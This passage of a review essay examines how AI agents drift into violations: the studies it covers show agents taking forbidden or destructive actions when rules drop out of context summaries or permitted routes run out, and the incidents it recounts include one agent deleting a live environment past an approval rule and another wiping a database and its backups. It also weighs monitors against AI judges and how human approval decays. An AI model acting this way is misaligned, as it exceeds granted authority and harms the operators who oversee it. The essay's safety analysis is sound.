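The table is enough to work out how likely an agent at "mild" is to reach a violation soon. Let Mₙ be the chance that it does so within n steps, and Eₙ the same chance for an agent at "elevated". On its next step, the mild agent has a 13% chance of violating at once. It has a 13% chance of moving to elevated with n − 1 steps left, and a 74% chance of staying at mild with n − 1 steps left. So

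Mₙ = 0.13 + 0.13 × Eₙ₋₁ + 0.74 × Mₙ₋₁

The elevated agent has a 7% chance of violating on every step, whether it stays at elevated or moves to critical, because both rows have the same figure in the last column. Its chance of getting through n steps without a violation is 0.93ⁿ, so Eₙ = 1 − 0.93ⁿ. The chance of a violation within two steps from mild is 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 + 0.74 × 0.13, or about 23.5%.

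| Steps | Violation from elevated or critical | Violation from mild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 45.4% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori give 46.3% for five steps from mild. The small difference is consistent with rounding in the published table.

Within each kind of task, higher levels carried higher risk. "Mild" looks more dangerous than "critical" in the table because the table pools different kinds of work. Mild states came up mostly in jobs that ended with the agent sending something, while an agent doing system administration might read a password, run a command, and remain at "critical" without sending anything. The 45% is an average over this particular mixture of jobs and doesn't describe any one of them.

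| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% |

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. The term overstates what the percentages measure, which is how soon a violation came. All hundred communication runs ended in a violation, so none had an earlier point at which the outcome was still open.

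Dhodapkar and Pishori also claim that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows largely from their model's assumptions that risk never falls and tasks never end. An agent at the "critical" level has a 7% chance of a violation at each step, so it has less than a 0.1% chance of getting through a hundred steps without one. But real agents finish their tasks, and 171 of the 357 recorded runs ended without a violation. If the model had a sixth level for "finished", violation would not be certain. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that their claim applies only to agents running indefinitely, and that the useful figure is the risk within a task's expected length.

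### A trajectory monitor against step-by-step judges

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor updates the record for each proposed action and uses a table to look up the chance of a violation for that kind of task. If the chance is above a threshold, it intervenes, such as by blocking the action or pausing for a person's approval. The lookup takes less than a microsecond. They compared the monitor with an AI judge (a second language model) that assessed each action by itself, a judge that also saw the three most recent actions, and a simple filter that flagged any network use and any code run with sensitive data. The test used 72 runs they had kept out of the table, 38 of which contained a violation.

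| Check | Violating runs it flagged | Safe runs it flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |
| AI judge, one action at a time | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| AI judge with three recent actions | 22 of 38 (57.9%) | 16 of 34 (47.1%) |
| Keyword filter | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) |

The monitor gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning, but the test doesn't show that tracking the agent's data and tools adds anything to knowing what kind of job it has. At face value, the results strongly support following the trajectory and suggest that giving a judge a little more history mainly makes it more suspicious of everything. However, a much cruder rule could have done as well as the monitor. The 72 test runs had the same mix of tasks and outcomes as the rest, so they should include about 20 communication runs, all violating, and 20 data-handling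 runs, 16 of them violating. Flagging every run of those two kinds before the agent had done anything would catch 36 of the 38 violations and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs, which exactly matches the monitor's scores.

The same rules that feed the monitor also define what counts as a violation, which creates a further difficulty. They record that an agent sent an e-mail after reading sensitive data, but not what it wrote. An agent that removed every personal detail gets the same label as one that attached the whole database. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. It could well explain the 100% rate, since a task that involves reading confidential correspondence and sending a reply will almost always count as a violation. If an AI judge correctly passed an e-mail with the personal details removed, the comparison would count that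 as a miss.

The keyword filter flagged every use of a network tool, and every violation requires one, so it should have flagged all 38 violations. It got credit for 17, apparently because a flag on the violating step itself counted as too late. That scoring is fair if the aim is advance warning, but a filter on outgoing e-mail doesn't need advance warning.

A small trial of 19 runs with a second model, Claude Haiku, produced similar violation rates. Dhodapkar and Pishori take this as early evidence that drift depends more on the task than on the model. But the rates would also be similar if the labels mostly recorded which tools each task required. A better test would have people read what the agents sent and would compare the checks within a single kind of task in which some runs leaked data and others didn't.

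### When the summary leaves out a rule

Counting how often risk rises doesn't explain why an agent takes the last step. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran an experiment on the causes. They varied three conditions independently:

- goal pressure, such as a deadline close at hand
- degraded constraints, meaning that the agent could no longer see the rules on what it was forbidden to do
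- unsafe opportunity, meaning that the software offered a forbidden action that would work

The second condition imitates how agent software handles long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the software periodically replaces the full history with a summary. A summary that covers what the agent has done and what remains can seem complete, but it can easily leave out what the agent must not do.

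The experiment covered six kinds of office and technical work, five models, and all eight combinations of the three conditions, with five repetitions of each, for a total of 1,200 simulated runs. The agent always had an acceptable option, even if it was only to report a problem and wait. Ying and her co-authors counted a violation only when an unauthorised action changed something outside the agent, so merely considering a forbidden action did not count.

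| Rules | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the agent | 0% | 9.3% |
| Missing from the summary | 0% | 55.0% |

The two zeros were inevitable, since an agent can't take an action that the software doesn't offer. The informative comparison is between 9.3% when the agent could see the rules and 55% when the rules were missing. Pressure mattered less. When the rules were missing and a forbidden action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though the rate fell for one of the five models. When the agent could see the rules, the rate rose from about 9% to 10%, judging by the published figures.

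Ying and colleagues then tested ten new domains with all three conditions against the agent. Violations occurred in 62% of 250 runs, and the rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models. When they repeated the same tasks with the rules restored and everything else unchanged, they found no violations in 250 runs. In four of the ten domains, they also tested shortening the history with a summary that kept the rules. This produced no violations in 100 runs, compared with a rate of 87% for the summary that left the rules out.

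One task shows how this fits the definition of cumulative drift. An operator asks the agent to prepare to reverse a failed software update, but not to carry out the reversal, and to wait for the person responsible if a test fails. The test fails. The summary then records the goal of restoring the service and that a direct reversal is available, but not the order to wait, and the agent reverses the update. This step is sensible given the summary, but it violates the original instruction. A second AI system that checked the action against the same summary would probably approve it. Ying and colleagues recommend keeping limits on authority as a permanent record that the software never compresses, which preserves the baseline.

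A missing rule may also explain some cases where an agent refuses to do something and then does it. In one run, the summary had dropped a requirement to get confirmation before publishing. The agent reported that it was holding back the release, then published it on its next turn. Nothing in its messages suggested that anything had changed.

The experimenters removed the rules deliberately, so their rates don't measure how often ordinary summaries lose them. If summaries lost the rules in 1 long task in 100, and every such task also offered a tempting forbidden action, a 62% violation rate would mean about 6 violations per 1,000 long tasks. If they lost the rules in 1 task in 5, there would be 124. Researchers could measure how often this happens fairly easily by comparing working agents' summaries with their original instructions.

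### When the permitted routes run out

Agents sometimes broke the rules even when they could see them. The 9.3% in the experiment is 28 runs, and the published rates for each model and task show that all 28 came from one kind of task, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only its own organisation's resources and report the task as blocked if it could not. Each model had ten such runs with the rule visible and an outside source available. DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 took the file from outside in all ten, GPT-5.6 Luna in eight, and the other two models in none.

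This task may differ from others because the agent looks in all the permitted places and finds nothing. Jiang and Tang (2026) studied that situation directly in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They use "agentic pressure" to mean the tension that builds as an agent finds it cannot both keep the rules and reach its goal. They altered three existing test collections, for travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added a medical scenario, so that the obvious way to succeed broke a rule. In some tasks no acceptable plan existed, and the right response was to refuse and explain why.

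In one travel task, the user had to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m. and the rules forbade flying. The agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tried several alternatives. It then decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgency, the agent explained that no permitted route was available and stopped.

The rule-keeping score was the share of applicable rules the agent satisfied, averaged over its steps. A run counted as a goal success if the agent achieved the goal, even by breaking rules, or gave a justified refusal in an impossible task.

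| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goal success, low pressure | Goal success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Under pressure, GPT-4o followed fewer rules and reached more goals, as one would expect if breaking a rule removes an obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed fewer rules but also reached fewer goals. A drop in rule-following therefore doesn't always bring more success, and some of it may come from difficulty with a harder task.

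Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning makes rule-breaking under pressure worse, because an able model can write itself a persuasive excuse. An AI judge rated how strongly each model's written reasoning justified breaking rules, and gave GPT-4o 4.6 out of 5 and Qwen3-8B only 1.6. The argument isn't convincing, because the two models' rule-keeping fell by similar proportions under pressure, about 23% for GPT-4o and 24% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-70B scored 3.5 on the same scale, but its rule-keeping fell by only 8%. GPT-4o also kept more rules under pressure than any other model in the study. GPT-4o was also the judge, so it rated its own reasoning.

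The study's results on remedies are more useful. Repeating the rules prominently in GPT-4o's instructions didn't help, and neither did asking it to review its own plan before acting (it kept 52.9% of the rules under pressure with the review and 54.5% without). Keeping messages about urgency and failed tools from the part of the agent that plans raised the share of rules kept from 46.8% to 55.8% for Gemini, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o. In preliminary tests, a separate check of the plan against the rules before the agent acted improved results by only 3.2%. If that figure holds up, a check has to be able to block an action, not just comment on it, to be much use against this kind of pressure.

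The two experiments tested different kinds of pressure, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Ying's agents had a deadline but also an acceptable course of action, and pressure hardly affected them when they could see the rules. Jiang and Tang's agents often had to choose between the goal and the rule, and pressure affected them a good deal. Urgency alone probably does little harm, and the danger comes when an agent has no permitted options left. The 28 runs with the missing file are consistent with this explanation.

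Evidence that nothing else works builds up over the run, but booking a forbidden flight is not cumulative drift in the strict sense, because a step check with access to the rule would catch it. A pilot study by Jiang and Tang comes closer to drift. They lengthened travel-planning tasks to more than fifty steps, or made the tools fail at random, without putting the goal in conflict with the rules. Both changes lowered the share of requirements that agents met, and the share fell more for the user's explicit demands than for common-sense ones.

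Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, later proposed a theory of these results. They treat pressure as the work still to do divided by the time or other resources left, multiplied by a factor for the user's urgency. In their model, an agent weighs the chance of failing, scaled up by the pressure, against a fixed penalty for breaking a rule. It breaks the rule when

pressure × (chance of failure if it complies − chance of failure if it doesn't) > penalty

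If the penalty is 1 and a compliant plan fails 90% of the time while a forbidden one fails 10% of the time, the agent breaks the rule once the pressure exceeds 1.25. Under this formula, an agent can follow a rule early in a task and break it later, even though neither the rule nor the model has changed.

It deserves little more weight than that. Jiang and colleagues call the equations conceptual abstractions and don't measure any of the quantities. Their ratio also doesn't support their claim that pressure must grow without limit as resources run out, even if nothing goes wrong. An agent with ten steps of work left and ten steps available has a ratio of 1. After nine smooth steps, it has one of each, and the ratio is still 1. Pressure rises only if the work overruns. Their table of results has the same figures as the earlier paper, so it is not a second experiment.

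### What a check of the final answer misses

Many organisations will be tempted to skip all this and simply check what the agent delivers. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, set out why that can fail. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and a reviewer accepts 80 of the answers. Four of those are visibly wrong. Another 16 look fine, but the agent relied on a document that didn't support its answer, or on a faulty tool result. The reviewer sees a failure rate of 4 in 100, while the true rate for whole runs is 20 in 100. In general,

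accepted failures = accepted answers that are visibly bad + accepted answers that look good but hide an earlier failure

A stricter check of the answer reduces only the first term, unless the earlier failures leave a trace in the answer. The same applies to harm an agent does along the way. For example, an agent may produce a perfect report for the team but copy customer data to an outside service while preparing it.

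Opoku and Banahene propose scoring the whole run. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the run's score is 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ). Ten steps that each score 0.05 give the run a score of about 0.40, so small risks add up. The operator then uses past runs graded by people or trusted tools to set a cut-off, the highest score at which a run is accepted. The number of failed past runs that the cut-off would accept, plus one, divided by the total number of past runs plus one, must not exceed a target. With 499 past runs and a target of 8%, the cut-off can accept at most 39 of the failed runs.

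This method, called conformal risk control, guarantees the target on average only if future runs resemble past ones. When conditions change, Opoku and Banahene's version gives more weight to similar past runs and is more conservative if there are few of them, but its guarantee is then only approximate.

The test used a simple program, with no language model, that looked up passages to answer questions and sometimes used a counting tool. Halfway through, the researchers made the lookups less reliable and the tasks harder. The target was 8%.

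| What the check examined | Failed runs accepted, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
| Request and lookup only | 14.5% |
| Whole run, with a fixed cut-off | 22.9% |
| Whole run, adjusted for changed conditions | 5.5% |

The final-answer check did badly, as expected from the argument, but so did the check that examined the whole run with a fixed cut-off. Examining the whole run was therefore not enough once the cut-off no longer suited the work.

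The 5.5% is not very reassuring, because the full method accepted only about 14% of the tasks. It stopped or referred the other 86%, compared with 56% for the final-answer check. Failures in 5.5% of all tasks therefore amount to about 40% of the answers it accepted. However, the test was severe, and the lookup failed in 91% of the harder tasks. In another of their tests, with questions from the same public collection, the lookup was the weak point, and a good check of that step alone did about as well as checking the whole run (0.9% against 1.0%).

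Those failures are compounding error, in which at least one step goes wrong. Cumulative drift is harder for this method to catch because the method scores each step separately before combining the scores. Reading a record, saving a file and sending an e-mail can together leak data. If each step looks harmless and scores 0.01, the combined score is only about 0.03 because none of the individual scores reflects the leak, and the agent goes ahead. To catch the leak, the score for sending has to depend on what the agent read earlier. The record of data, tools and reversibility provides that information.

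## How authority passes from people to AI through repeated use

A monitor that detects a risky sequence of actions can pause an AI agent and ask a person to approve the next step. This protection depends on the person examining the request. Someone who has approved several hundred requests without finding a problem may approve the next one in two seconds, in which case the system has in effect made the decision, even though the written procedure may still assign it to a person.

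### From advice to notification

The table shows one way this could happen in a hospital pharmacy, an invented example in which an AI system helps to prepare orders.

| Stage | What the AI system does | What the pharmacist does | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests a dose on request | Works out the dose and compares | Pharmacist |
| Default choice | Fills in the dose on the form | Changes it if it looks wrong | Pharmacist for unusual orders, AI for the rest |
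| Routine approval | Prepares the whole order | Approves it, often without reading it | Mostly AI |
| Action reported afterwards | Sends the order | Reads a daily list | AI |

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective influence over what is decided). *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. Real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative, so a system that proposes the options can acquire it while managers keep the right to sign off. In the pharmacy, the pharmacist keeps formal authority until the last stage, but most of the real authority has passed to the AI by the third.

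Staff can start approving the system's actions routinely out of habit, without any decision by management. Letting the system act before anyone approves requires someone to change a setting, and the main argument for the change is likely to be the approval record. That record would look much the same if the system were almost always right or if staff had stopped reading what they approved. If pharmacists approve 99.8% of orders unchanged, a manager could reasonably conclude that their approval only adds delay, even if they have stopped reading the orders.

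*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a similar progression in software security. A person "in the loop" approves each action, a person "on the loop" watches a stream of actions, and a person "out of the loop" gets a summary afterwards. Causes of the progression include fading attention and machine speed. If a system can repair a security flaw in seconds but has to wait an hour for approval, the organisation will be under pressure to drop the approval.

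Some of the real authority may go to the company that supplied the model. Park gave four language models 20 business decisions with two options each and varied the circumstances, for example by describing a crisis, to see whether the recommendation would change. The models included versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training (the stage at which a developer trains a model towards values such as honesty and safety). The later version changed its recommendation much less readily, and the leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Some rigidity is desirable because it stops a model from recommending something harmful. But a manager who routinely accepts the model's recommendations also accepts priorities that the supplier chose, probably without knowing what they are.

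### Why people check less

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a usually reliable system less. It overlaps with automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. The paper describes errors of omission and errors of commission. A pharmacist makes an error of omission by missing a dangerous drug interaction because the system gave no alert, and an error of commission by sending a wrong dose because the system filled it in.

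According to Ghanem, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) found that experts as well as novices become complacent, and that training and instructions do little to prevent it. Telling people to be careful can even make them perform worse. In an image-classification experiment with simulated AI advice that got worse partway through, participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice did worse than those without that instruction.

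Checking less can be a reasonable way to save time. Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and finds any error, while a missed error causes 100 minutes of extra work. Checking then saves time only if the chance of an error is above 2%. A simple estimate of that chance, after n correct results and no wrong ones, is 1/(n + 2). The estimate is about 8% after 10 correct results and 2% after 48, so from then on a person who wants to save time will stop checking.

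The reasoning fails if a missed error could kill a patient, because the harm is then far worse than losing 100 minutes. It also fails once the pharmacist stops checking, because an unnoticed error looks like another success. After 1,000 orders the pharmacist may feel that the chance of an error is about 0.1%, but if they checked only the first 48, the evidence still supports an estimate of 2%.

Familiarity can have this effect even on people who know a system well. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while dealing with e-mails and calls. Kahn and colleagues date his test to the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot. The driver in that crash had used the system regularly for months. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)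 reports that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last journey, and that his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, about 1%, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Because the system usually worked, inattention had come to feel safe, as it had for the Uber operator in Tempe.

Management theorists use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically because they accept the authority behind them. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply the idea to AI agents, which will generally comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety filter. They warn that in a long chain of delegation each agent may pass a subtle mistake along. The pharmacist's routine approval could do the same, even though the hospital put a person there to question what arrives.

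But people don't always defer to AI. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists gave too little weight to the predictions of an AI tool trained on roughly a quarter of a million X-rays. In a related experiment on fact-checking, people underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. Neither result rules out complacency after months of use. Still, a manager should find out whether staff rely on AI too much or too little before trying to correct them, because a campaign against over-reliance could make radiologists like these perform worse.

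### Losing the ability to check

A person who wants to check an AI's work may no longer be able to do it well. K. Bauer and colleagues studied how reliance on a decision aid affects skill in *The Dependency Dilemma* (2026). According to a summary in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026), people who encountered the system's errors early learned how far to rely on it and kept their own skill, while those who did not relied on it too much. If this holds in workplaces, a trial period without errors could prepare people poorly to supervise a system. Organisations often start with easy cases, which makes such a trial more likely.

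How people use the tool also seems to matter. In randomised experiments on mathematics and reading, participants did better while they had AI help, but when researchers removed it after only 10 to 15 minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than a control group. Kuhn and colleagues also report that 61% of those with AI used it mainly to get answers, and their unaided scores fell below their own earlier ones. The 27% who asked for hints and explanations improved. Participants chose how to use the tool, so motivation may explain part of the difference, although the groups had similar scores beforehand.

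The best-known evidence about experienced professionals is a 2025 study of endoscopists in Poland, each of whom had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their centres introduced an AI system that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the live image. The system was available only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

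The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other explanations are possible. Workload rose from 795 procedures in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, still below the earlier rate without it. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

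The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it doesn't show that AI caused the decline. A stronger test would randomly assign some centres to receive the system later and follow all of them for a year or more. The long follow-up would also show whether skill keeps falling, settles at a lower level, or recovers.

### How MCAS gained authority

Authority can also grow when engineers extend what a system is allowed to do. One example is MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, which was conventional rule-based automation rather than AI. In certain conditions, it pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

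Boeing first intended MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests in 2016, its engineers found that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, close to a stall, so they extended MCAS to cover those conditions.

| | Early design | At certification in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High-speed manoeuvres | Low speeds as well |
| What triggered it | A steep angle of the wing to the airflow, together with high g-force | The angle alone, from one sensor |
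| Largest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The new limit was about four times the old one, and MCAS could act again after the pilots had corrected it. Because the g-force condition had been removed, a single faulty sensor could also trigger MCAS.

Each change had an engineering reason, and the new version corrected the handling problem. But Boeing had assessed the hazard of an unwanted activation based on the early design. It judged that the extension did not make the hazard more severe, and it did not send the regulator, the FAA, certification documents detailing the change. The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the extension, but that key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not. The FAA had also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

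The NTSB also found that Boeing's simulator tests had checked how pilots would respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement, but had not reproduced the several alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

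MCAS is only partly a case of cumulative drift, since federal prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA about it. It also differs from the pharmacy case because the pilots never chose to rely on MCAS, which most of them had not heard of. But in both cases, the people who were supposed to supervise or approve the system had an outdated idea of what it could do. After comparing Boeing and Airbus cockpits, Kahn and colleagues recommend that developers justify any departure from an established design philosophy and make it clear to existing users. For MCAS, someone also needed to reassess the whole function against its original description whenever its limits changed.

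### Permissions that outlive their purpose

AI agents can gain authority in a third way, by keeping or inheriting permissions granted for another purpose. Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents from two public repositories and sorted them into 12 types of failure, with some incidents counted under several types. They found 56 cases of "accumulated behavioural drift", in which an agent moved away from its intended role or from what its user wanted. In 44 cases, permissions or decisions that users had delegated for one purpose carried over to other purposes.

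An AI agent running an office vending business shows the first type. Over three weeks, customers talked it into lowering prices and giving away goods until the business went broke. The category is broader than cumulative drift, since it also includes Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 chatbot that became abusive within sixteen hours because of its users. A milder example of spreading permissions is Microsoft Copilot, which kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

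A serious example of inherited authority occurred at Amazon in December 2025. When Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, took on a bug fix, it inherited the elevated access an engineer had for their own job. That access let it bypass a rule that two people must approve any change to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild an environment, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards, although this was at least the second such disruption in a few months.

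Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent took over the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions. One could also see the outage as an ordinary access-control mistake, since an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. Narrower permissions for everyone would address that mistake. If the problem is that the agent took the engineer's place in the approval process, Amazon would also need a rule that an agent's action never counts as the decision of the person whose account it uses.

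Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these figures can't show how common such failures are. The repositories depend largely on press reports, which tend to cover severe harm and consumer products, and companies rarely publicise failures that they catch themselves. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed about 228 relevant cases in all.

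For research on drift, the study has the same weakness as accident reports, because it includes only incidents in which an agent caused failure or harm. The repositories also don't record how many actions an agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone had to approve the harmful action. An investigator would need both details to trace how authority passed from people to the agent.

### What an approval in the log proves

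Even a complete internal log may mislead an investigator if it shows that a person approved the harmful action. The entry looks like a decision, so investigators tend to ask whether a more careful person would have caught the error, and the answer depends on when the error happened.

Suppose the pharmacy's AI system prepares 400 orders a month, two of them wrong. The pharmacist examines 90% of the orders in the first month, and a fifth fewer each month than the month before. When the pharmacist examines a wrong order, they have an 80% chance of finding the error.

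| Month | Orders examined | Chance of catching a given error | Errors missed, on average | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 72% | 0.6 | Approved by pharmacist |
| 3 | 58% | 46% | 1.1 | Approved by pharmacist |
| 6 | 29% | 24% | 1.5 | Approved by pharmacist |
| 12 | 8% | 6% | 1.9 | Approved by pharmacist |

If the hospital tested the pharmacist in the first month and put 72% in its safety analysis, it would claim nearly twelve times as much protection as it had a year later. A re-enactment after an accident could also overstate protection, because a volunteer who expects an error, like the police officer looking for a pedestrian in Tempe, will behave more like the pharmacist in the first month.

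This affects each method of accident analysis differently. In a fault tree, an analyst would have to date the probability that the operator misses the error. An analyst using HFACS might record the last approval as an unsafe act by the pharmacist, although it was much like thousands of earlier ones. CAST fits better because the analyst asks why skimming seemed right, and would find that it had worked for months and that managers had probably welcomed the speed. All three methods still require evidence of how the person's checking had changed.

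The number of rejections can mislead investigators when there are few errors to find. With an error rate of 0.5%, even a perfect reviewer would have about a 13% chance of finding nothing to reject in 400 orders. Over 1,000 orders the chance falls below 1%, so a long run without a rejection is much stronger evidence that someone has stopped reading. Investigators could also check how long each approval took and whether the reviewer opened the patient's record. Time alone doesn't prove judgement, since a reviewer anchored by the agent's explanation may spend ten minutes and still miss the fault.

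### Flagging growth that nobody granted

An organisation may find it easier to track what an agent does than how carefully a person thinks. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes a check for agents whose range of actions grows without a recorded decision to widen it. The paper defines a delegation as a lasting authorisation that a user or service gives to an agent.

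For each delegation, software lists every combination of tool type, action, resource type and data sensitivity that the agent has used, including in actions by any other agents it started. Early activity supplies the baseline. The software raises a flag if the agent later uses a new, high-impact combination and the record contains no approval that broadened its authority.

In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the last quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches customer records, both plausible steps. Then it reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a widely read chat channel. The pay data and the posting are both new, so the software would flag them unless someone had approved the wider scope. The software compares what an agent does with what someone authorised, and can do so for as long as the delegation lasts, whereas the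 risk record that Dhodapkar and Pishori proposed measures how dangerous a single task has become.

Ordinary logs don't contain enough information to show which delegation each action belongs to. Suppose a user delegates two jobs to an agent, which works on both at once, and the log shows it reading documents and posting messages in turn. An investigator could assign all the document actions to one job and all the messages to the other, or divide both between the jobs, and the log would fit either account. Mishra and Sharad therefore put a gateway between the agent and its tools to label each action with its delegation when the action occurs.

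The proposal for detecting growth is only a sketch. Their experiments examine whether the labels allow investigators to reconstruct a delegation, and at what cost, but not how often a flag would be right. The design also has some blind spots:

- An agent that starts with a very wide range of actions gets a very wide baseline.
- The list records kinds of action but not quantities, so reading ten customer records looks the same as reading ten thousand.
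- The required vocabulary has only four actions (read, write, share and invoke), so unless the operator adds "delete", a deletion like Kiro's could look like one more write.
- The gateway can't see anything the agent does through another route.

A recorded grant of authority may also be broader than anyone realised. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent at the company PocketOS that used an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed it to destroy live data, and the agent deleted the company's main database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. Flagging the deletion afterwards would have helped investigators but would not have saved the data.

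The check also assumes that a recorded approval reflects someone's judgement. If a manager approves every request for wider access without reading it, the software will find a grant each time and raise no alert. It can detect growth in what an agent does without permission, but not whether the people who give permission still exercise judgement.

### Whether more approvals would help

Ghanem argues that requiring more human approvals everywhere, the natural response to an outage like Kiro's, would speed up complacency because people would face even more requests that need no correction. He infers this from research on automation and does not compare organisations with many and few approvals, but the inference is plausible. If 10 dangerous requests are spread among 1,000, a reviewer sees 99 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If the organisation can identify 50 requests that include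 the same 10, one in five should be stopped, and the reviewer has a good reason to stay alert.

Wang and colleagues list several ways an approval step can fail even if the rules require it. An agent may skip the step, the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, an agent may inherit the approver's standing, or approval may decay into a rubber stamp. Adding more approvals would help mainly where the step is missing, and could make rubber-stamping more likely.

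Ghanem proposes that an accountable person instead define an "action envelope" in advance, containing only actions the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time. The system may take these actions alone, and staff audit them later. Any other action needs approval or is forbidden. This lets people exercise judgement when they have time to do so. But reversibility can itself drift, because each action can reduce the organisation's ability to reverse the next. If a company has five copies of its data, deleting one is reversible because four remain. After four deletions, each reversible when it was made, the company has no backup. The envelope therefore needs a fixed minimum, such as "never fewer than three copies".

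*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform operator who kept a small number of important decisions for herself. She had no formal training in software engineering and used AI agents to write the code and do much of the technical review. She could not have built the system alone or checked it line by line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

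She delegated most of the work to the agents but kept the authority to decide which results became permanent. She approved or revised each plan before they began, and nothing reached the live system until she had tried it in a private test version and explicitly approved it. The agents had no access to live patient data. They could propose lessons for future sessions, but she decided which ones to keep, so they couldn't gradually rewrite their own rules.

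This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended, but less well for things she knew about only through software. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks had failed to run and the other 90 had passed, it would have shown 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

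Her formal authority covered all of these functions, but for backups and audits the monitors had much of the real authority, because they determined what she knew. She responded by having the agents deliberately recreate particular faults to see whether the corresponding checks failed, and told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." When Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with outside security standards and rules she had not consulted while building them, the checks covered 69 of 84 items.

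The case shows that one person can delegate most of a job and still control its consequential decisions, at least for a time. But it covers only one operator on one platform, with no comparison group, and she had helped design the arrangement she was describing. Ferris and Bonilla also did not measure whether she examined the test version as closely in the sixth month as in the first.

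## How shared dependencies make safeguards fail together

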